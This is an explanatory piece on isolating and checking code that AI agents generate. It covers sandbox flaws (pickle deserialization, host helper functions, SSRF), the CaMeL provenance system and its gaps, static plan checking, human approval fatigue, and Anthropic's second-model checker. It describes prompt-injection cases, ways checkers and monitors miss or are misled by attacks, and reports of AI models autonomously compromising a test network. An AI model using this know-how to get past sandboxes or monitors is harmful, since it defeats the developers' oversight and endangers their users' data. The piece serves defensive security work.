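The host has to read the results that the program sends back. smolagents used pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which can store almost anything, including tables and models. Rebuilding these objects may require calling functions named in the data, so Python will run code of the sender's choosing when the host loads a hostile pickle.

The isolation failed because generated code in the container could influence the bytes returned to the host, and the host loaded those bytes without validating them, in its own process and with all of its access. Zero Day Initiative traces CVE-2025-14931 to this lack of validation. The flaw was in the remote executor, so it affected developers who had followed the advice to move away from LocalPythonExecutor. They were still better off than with plain `exec`, because an attacker needed code written for this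 particular flaw.

The fix is to use a format that can hold only data, such as JSON. Reading JSON never calls a function that the sender has named. By version 1.26.0, smolagents' remote executors used JSON by default and raised an error for any object that JSON couldn't represent safely. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) lists versions up to 1.23.0 as affected and says that no solution is available, so a developer who relies on it could miss the change.

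Hugging Face kept pickle as an option for older applications. With `allow_pickle=True`, smolagents tries JSON first and falls back to pickle with a warning. In its documentation, Hugging Face advises developers to use the option only if they fully trust the execution environment. Hardly any code agent meets that condition, because developers usually use a remote environment to run code they don't trust.

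With JSON, a program can no longer pass a pandas table directly to the host, but the table can stay in a variable inside the environment, where the agent's next program can use it. Only the final figures need to be sent to the host. If the host needs the whole table, the program can return it as rows of text and numbers.

### Helper functions on the host

Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs generated Python in an isolated cloud session. Applications often need to move files into or out of the session, so the plugin includes upload and download functions. These functions run on the host because the application's files are there.

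CVE-2026-25592 arose because the .NET version of Semantic Kernel marked its download function as a tool the model could call, which Microsoft says was accidental. The model could choose where on the host the function saved a file, and nothing checked the location. Anyone who could influence the model might therefore place a file where the host would later execute it, even though the cloud session worked as intended.

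Microsoft removed the marker in version 1.71.0, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check on the destination path for developers who call the function from their own code. The check converts the path to its full form, resolving any steps that lead back out of the folder the path seems to name, and then compares the result with a list of permitted folders.

The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a hostile request could copy a private file into the session, where generated code could read it. Microsoft added similar protections for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

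Removing the marker was the more important repair, because the model did not need to choose where files were saved on the host. The application could save every downloaded file in a dedicated folder, under a name it generated. A security review of an isolated agent should list every function that runs outside the boundary, including those that come with the framework, and check which ones the model can call.

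### Requests to internal services

Generated code that runs on a company machine with network access can send data to the internet and also reach the company's internal services, such as a stock database or an administration page. These services often accept requests from any machine on the office network, but outsiders can't reach them directly. Security engineers call an attack that uses the code to reach them server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets a trusted server to make the request.

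CVE-2026-2654, the `requests` flaw in smolagents' local executor, is of this kind. INCIBE lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.24.0 as affected and scores the flaw between 5.3 and 6.5, depending on the CVSS version. It also notes that the exploit is public and that the vendor did not respond to the report. A medium score seems fair for the average installation, but the harm depends almost entirely on what the machine can reach. There may be no harm on a student's laptop, but a cloud server may be able to reach the service that issues its own credentials.

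Moving the code into a container on the same server doesn't necessarily fix this, because the container may still reach the same internal addresses. A remote sandbox run by another company is usually outside the office network, so it can't reach internal services unless someone connects it to them. It can still send data to the internet if its egress policy allows it.

The sales assistant avoids the problem because it has no network access. An agent that has to fetch web pages could send its requests through a proxy, a separate server that checks each destination against an allowlist and refuses internal addresses. After the CERT Coordination Center reported that CrewAI's search tools didn't check web addresses, CrewAI changed them to reject private and internal addresses, including those of cloud credential services.

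Checking a name alone is not enough because its owner can change the address it points to. Sandlock looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address for the whole run. Wang and Zheng point out that attacker-controlled endpoints may share an approved address with a legitimate service, so Sandlock can also restrict the website name, the path and the type of request. For encrypted traffic, this requires the sandboxed program to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read its messages.

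### Flaws in the isolation software

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published vulnerabilities in five isolation engines and about 3,500 in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026. Most of the kernel vulnerabilities are irrelevant to any one sandbox, but more of them matter for containers, which expose the host's kernel directly to generated code. One engine had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't count this in its favour because researchers may not have looked for any.

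Network filters can fail too. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data reach destinations outside the approved list. AIR had seen no evidence of exploitation and said Vercel needed time to develop a fix.

AI models, as well as skilled human attackers, can now find weaknesses of this kind. Rashidi's survey cites a benchmark of deliberately weakened containers in which capable models found and exploited the faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a harder test from December, in which both of these OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every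 time.

The institute tested an entire network rather than a code sandbox, and it switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how likely generated code is to escape from a particular microVM, but it does make it unwise to assume that a weakness is safe because finding it takes rare expertise. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

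The practical response is mostly maintenance. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but products built on those engines took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new versions. A company should therefore find out which engine version its sandbox uses. It should also put as little as possible in the sandbox, so that attackers must escape it to get anything valuable, and monitor the host for unexpected programs and connections in case they do.

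### What isolation cannot stop

Generated code can misuse anything the application deliberately gives it. Suppose the host copies every reseller's orders into the container and relies on the model to show each reseller only their own. If a dishonest reseller asks for a rival's figures, the program can print them without touching the host or opening a connection, and the application then displays them in the chat. NVIDIA's testers extracted credentials in much the same way, by persuading agents with working egress controls to reveal them in conversation.

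The company can prevent this by filtering the rows before they enter the container. A fixed function on the host would look up who is logged in and copy only that reseller's orders. The model could then write any program without exposing the rival's figures, because they wouldn't be in the container.

Tools raise the same problem with more serious consequences. If the application gives generated code a function that sends email or changes an order, the boundary has to let those calls through. A hostile program can call the function with a recipient or amount the attacker chose, and the host will carry out the request. The function needs to check each argument itself, just as it would if the model called it directly.

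Wang and Zheng explain why a single sandbox can't solve this in general. The danger comes from combining private data, hostile text and a way to communicate with the outside, and a legitimate task may need all three. For example, a sales assistant might read a distributor's spreadsheet, compare it with the company's orders and email a report. They suggest dividing such a task into stages with different permissions, so that one stage reads the spreadsheet without network access and another sends the email without access to the spreadsheet's text.

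The stages still have to exchange data, which could include hostile text. If the first stage passes on whatever it finds in the country column, that column could contain instructions for the next model. The application can reduce the risk by accepting only numbers and country names from a fixed list. This works well for a sales ranking but badly for a summary of customers' complaints, where the employee wants the text itself.

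Isolation also doesn't affect whether an answer is true. A hostile note might lead the model to write a program that leaves out one country or doubles another's sales. Even in a perfect sandbox, that program would run and return five plausible totals in valid JSON. If the company uses the ranking to decide where to send stock, the attacker has influenced that decision without escaping the sandbox. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing explicitly leaves it to the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output.

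An honest mistake can cause similar damage. If the program that deleted repeat purchases as duplicates ran on a copy of the orders inside a container, the original file would be unharmed. But if the application then saved the result over the original, the company would lose the same year of records. The host should keep the original and not use the returned file in its place until someone has checked it.

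The application can test some results automatically by confirming that each country exists, that no total is negative, and that the country totals add up to a figure from a fixed function. These checks would catch a missing country or a doubled total, but not sales credited to the wrong country. Such checks are also hardest to write for the unusual questions that justify generated code, because nobody has worked out the right answer in advance.

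## Checking and limiting generated code before it acts

A sandbox protects the host, but a hostile program inside it can still misuse any data and functions the application supplies. Developers who must run generated code can reduce that danger by giving the program very few functions, tracking where its data came from, or having a person or another program check the code before it runs.

### Programs that start with no access

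In a capability-limited interpreter, a generated program can calculate, but it can't affect anything outside itself except through functions the developer grants it. If it tries to read a file and the developer hasn't granted a function for that, the attempt fails, so nobody has to judge whether the program is hostile.

The company behind LangChain released an interpreter of this kind in 2026 for Deep Agents, its agent framework. Lovell (2026), in *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox*, contrasts it with a container, which starts with files and a shell that the developer must restrict. The interpreter starts with only JavaScript's language features, such as variables and loops. It runs programs in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that LangChain compiles to WebAssembly, so a bug in QuickJS should not expose the host's memory.

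For the sales assistant, the developer could grant one function:

```python
agent = create_deep_agent(
    model=model,
    middleware=[CodeInterpreterMiddleware(ptc=[load_orders], subagents=False)],
)
```

The `ptc` setting is an allowlist of functions that generated programs may call. The second setting stops them from starting other agents. To rank the countries, the model would write something like this:

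```javascript
const orders = await tools.loadOrders({ year: 2025 });
const totals = {};
for (const order of orders) {
  totals[order.country] = (totals[order.country] ?? 0) + order.amount;
}
Object.entries(totals).sort((a, b) => b[1] - a[1]).slice(0, 5);
```

When the program calls `loadOrders`, the host runs the real function with the database password and copies the rows into the interpreter. Unlike a Python program, the JavaScript program can't follow links from the function to the password, because it has only a name that triggers a call to the host. The dishonest reseller can still get the model to write a program that looks for the application's settings, but no granted function reads them. The note in the spreadsheet can't cause the customer list to be sent anywhere, because no granted function sends anything.

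The protection depends on which functions are on the list. If the company adds `send_email`, a hostile program can email the orders to an attacker. Lovell cites a rule from Meta that an agent should have at most two of three things: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. With `send_email`, the sales assistant would have all three.

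Developers can also lose a safeguard without noticing. Deep Agents lets them require human approval before the model uses a particular tool, but LangChain's *Interpreters* documentation warns that the framework does not enforce this requirement when a generated program calls the tool. If a company required approval for every email and then added `send_email` to the allowlist, generated programs could send emails without approval.

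The default limits are 64 MB of memory, five seconds of running time and 256 tool calls per program. The five seconds exclude time spent waiting for tools (LangChain, 2026), so a program that made 256 two-second database queries in a row could occupy the database for more than eight minutes.

Isolation also depends on the version of *quickjs-rs*, the LangChain package that supplies the engine. An earlier release ran QuickJS directly in the host process, and LangChain warned that the package was "not a host-memory isolation boundary". By July 2026, LangChain's *quickjs-rs* (2026) ran the engine in WebAssembly, so the main way for code to escape is through a flaw in the WebAssembly runtime. LangChain still recommends adding a container or separate process if customers who don't trust one another share the service. Parts of its documentation describe the older design, so developers should check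 which version they have installed.

The main drawback is that generated programs can't install libraries or use pandas. Changing the language wouldn't help much. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison explores a similar design for MicroPython, a small version of Python that can't run pandas either.

### How CaMeL tracks the origin of data

A capability-limited interpreter treats every call to `send_email` alike, although an email to someone the employee named is safer than one to an address from a distributor's spreadsheet. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, distinguishes between the two. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL extends his 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

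Suppose an employee asks the sales assistant to email the top five countries to the contact named in a distributor's spreadsheet.

1. **Planning.** A privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available functions. It writes the whole program before anything opens the spreadsheet.
2. **Reading.** A special interpreter starts running the program. It opens the spreadsheet and marks the contents as untrusted, and the privileged model never sees them.
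3. **Extraction.** The interpreter passes the spreadsheet to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns one value, an email address.
4. **Tracking.** The address came from the spreadsheet, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted too.
5. **Checking.** Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy that the developer wrote for `send_email`. The policy examines the arguments and their origins, then allows or denies the call. Here it could refuse, or ask the employee to confirm the address.

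The program might look like this:

```python
sheet = read_spreadsheet("distributor.xlsx")
contact = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact's email address", sheet)
ranking = top_countries(year=2025, count=5)
send_email(recipient=contact, body=ranking)
```

A hostile note can't add a line to this program, because the privileged model finished writing it without seeing the note. The note can only change the value of `contact`. Willison's original design had no defence against that, a flaw Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding. CaMeL also records who may read each value, so a policy can stop private figures from going to a trusted address whose owner isn't allowed to see them.

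CaMeL assumes that the request is trustworthy. The dishonest reseller writes the request and can therefore influence which steps the program takes. An employee who pastes a distributor's email into the chat accidentally gives the distributor the same influence. CaMeL's policies still apply in both cases, so how well it protects a public chat depends on how good those policies are.

### What CaMeL costs

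Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office applications. Testers plant hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its original evaluation. Later tests by other teams found much lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), all 629 attacks on CaMeL failed, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks. Both teams were promoting rival systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code for its test, so these completion rates may be unusually low.

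Some tasks fail because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. With an unfamiliar spreadsheet, for example, it would have to write the program without first printing a few rows to learn the column names. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by running CaMeL without any policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

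The policies cause further losses. Switching them on halves the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completes, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). Asking the user could recover some of the lost tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests another system that limits what agents may do, reports a loss of 13.9 points under strict enforcement and 8.6 in an interactive version.

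CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

A method with less overhead keeps the ordinary loop of tool calls and checks only where each argument came from. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that adds 0.16 milliseconds per call. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 0.79% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. That result relied on a detector learned from recorded runs, without which 11.1% of attacks succeeded. The monitor identifies untrusted data by matching values, so it might miss a value that the model has reworded.

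### Where origin tracking fails

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with false data alone, such as a spreadsheet that lists the attacker's address as a distributor's contact. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2 without added defences, and 23.1% against CaMeL's normal mode. None succeeded against CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influences the program's choices. But the paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real applications than for a benchmark.

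Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. When a program sets a variable inside an `if` statement, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if that branch runs. If the program skips the branch because of a secret, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret even though it is still labeled public. An attacker would need the privileged model to write a program with this structure, which is hard to arrange through a spreadsheet that the model never reads but easier for a hostile user.

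Using several agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent directed one agent that read a database of job applicants and another that sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The database agent and the main agent both handled a hostile instruction in the database as untrusted data, but the main agent then included that data in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

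Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately between agents and having the interpreter enforce the separation. In their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and 0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so most of the improvement was in older models.

### Checking every path through a plan

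Static analysis examines a program without running it. It is a weak defence for ordinary Python, as the PandasAI case showed, but it works better on the restricted programs that CaMeL's privileged model writes. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe an extension that turns such a program into a diagram of every path it could take. At an `if` statement, the diagram follows both branches. At a loop, it allows for any number of repetitions. A tool called a model checker then tests the developer's rules on every path. For the sales assistant, one rule could be:

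**AG**(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every step on every path", so the rule forbids any email to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. This all happens before the application calls any functions, so there is nothing to undo.

Rules can also cover the order of events, for example by requiring approval before the agent sends any email. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. Their checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours the checker because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

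Some facts, such as who can currently open a shared file, are available only when the program runs, so the checker could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. It can also reject safe programs because it analyzes paths that would never occur in practice. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, both CaMeL and the checker blocked 17 of them.

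### Human approval

A person can also check each program before it runs, but people become careless when they have to approve many requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding assistant approve 97% of permission requests. In a study Anthropic arranged with 1,053 paid testers, one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

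Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic checker, and the testers might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, refusing 13.6% of openly dangerous commands is very poor, and generated programs are usually harder to judge than single commands.

People may make better approval decisions when they are asked fewer and clearer questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude's overall plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably just wanted a different plan, but the difference suggests that users were reading the plans. An employee using the sales assistant can't be expected to review JavaScript, but could answer a question such as "Send this ranking to an address you have never used?" CaMeL's policies can limit such questions to cases where the recipient is untrusted. Even then, Willison worries that users who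 see too many questions will approve everything.

Approval also takes time. LangChain's interpreter can save a paused program's memory and resume it after a person answers, even days later.

### A second model as the checker

A second language model can review every program without fatigue. NVIDIA judged that PandasAI's checker of this kind could still be bypassed, but did not publish a success rate for attacks on it. An attacker who influences the program could include text meant to mislead the checker.

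Anthropic tries to limit this influence by controlling what its checker reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. The checker therefore doesn't read a note in a spreadsheet directly, although the agent might copy part of the note into a program that the checker does read.

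The checker works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about anything the first has flagged. Anthropic measured both on its own data:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

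The second stage removes most false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions missed. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

In the later study, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than they blocked themselves. Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% still got through. Willison also distrusts AI-based protection because it does not always give the same answer, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

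Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with the checker on. This result provides little evidence about the checker, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without the checker.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This limits an attacker's retries within one session, but not across the many companies that may open the same malicious spreadsheet.

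### Guarantees and detection

Some of these controls work regardless of what program the model writes. If the developer never gives the program a function for sending email, no wording of the attack can make it send any. Human approval and review by a second model depend on the reviewer noticing the danger, so an attack may succeed if it is disguised differently or tried again.

| Method | Holds whatever the model writes? | Attacks stopped | Tasks lost | Added delay | Remaining risk |
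|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-limited interpreter | Yes | Any action that needs a function the developer didn't grant | Those that need libraries, files or a shell | No published measurement | Misuse of granted functions, flaws in the WebAssembly runtime |
| CaMeL | Yes, within its policies | 99.3% to 100% of planted instructions in two tests | 13 to 22 points without policies, more with them | Nearly three times the tokens | Hostile users, false data, incomplete policies |
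| Origin checks on ordinary tool calls | Only for data the monitor recognises | Success rate cut from 47.7% to 0.79% | None in the test | 0.16 ms per call | Reworded data |
| Static check of a restricted program | Yes, for the rules it can express | 7 of 7 unsafe test plans | Some safe programs | No published measurement | Facts known only at runtime, missing rules |
| Static filter on ordinary Python | No | Mostly crude attacks | Programs that resemble attacks | Usually small | Disguised code, indirect routes |
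| Human approval | No | 13.6% of dangerous commands | Few, since users approve 97% of requests | Seconds to days | Fatigue, code that people can't judge |
| Second model | No | 89% of the same commands | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | One or two model calls per checked action | Missed attacks, repeated attempts |

These figures don't all come from the same test, so they can't be used to rank the methods precisely. The human and the second model were given the same commands, so their results can be compared directly. CaMeL was tested on a different problem, planted instructions in simulated applications.

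A guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. smolagents' restrictions were meant to hold whatever the model wrote, but researchers found ways around them. Garby and colleagues tried to rule out such mistakes by building their agent on a small language and using the proof checker Lean to prove that the language's data tracking is sound. In AgentDojo's banking tests, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof shows that labels follow the data correctly, but the developer still has to decide which uses of that data are safe.
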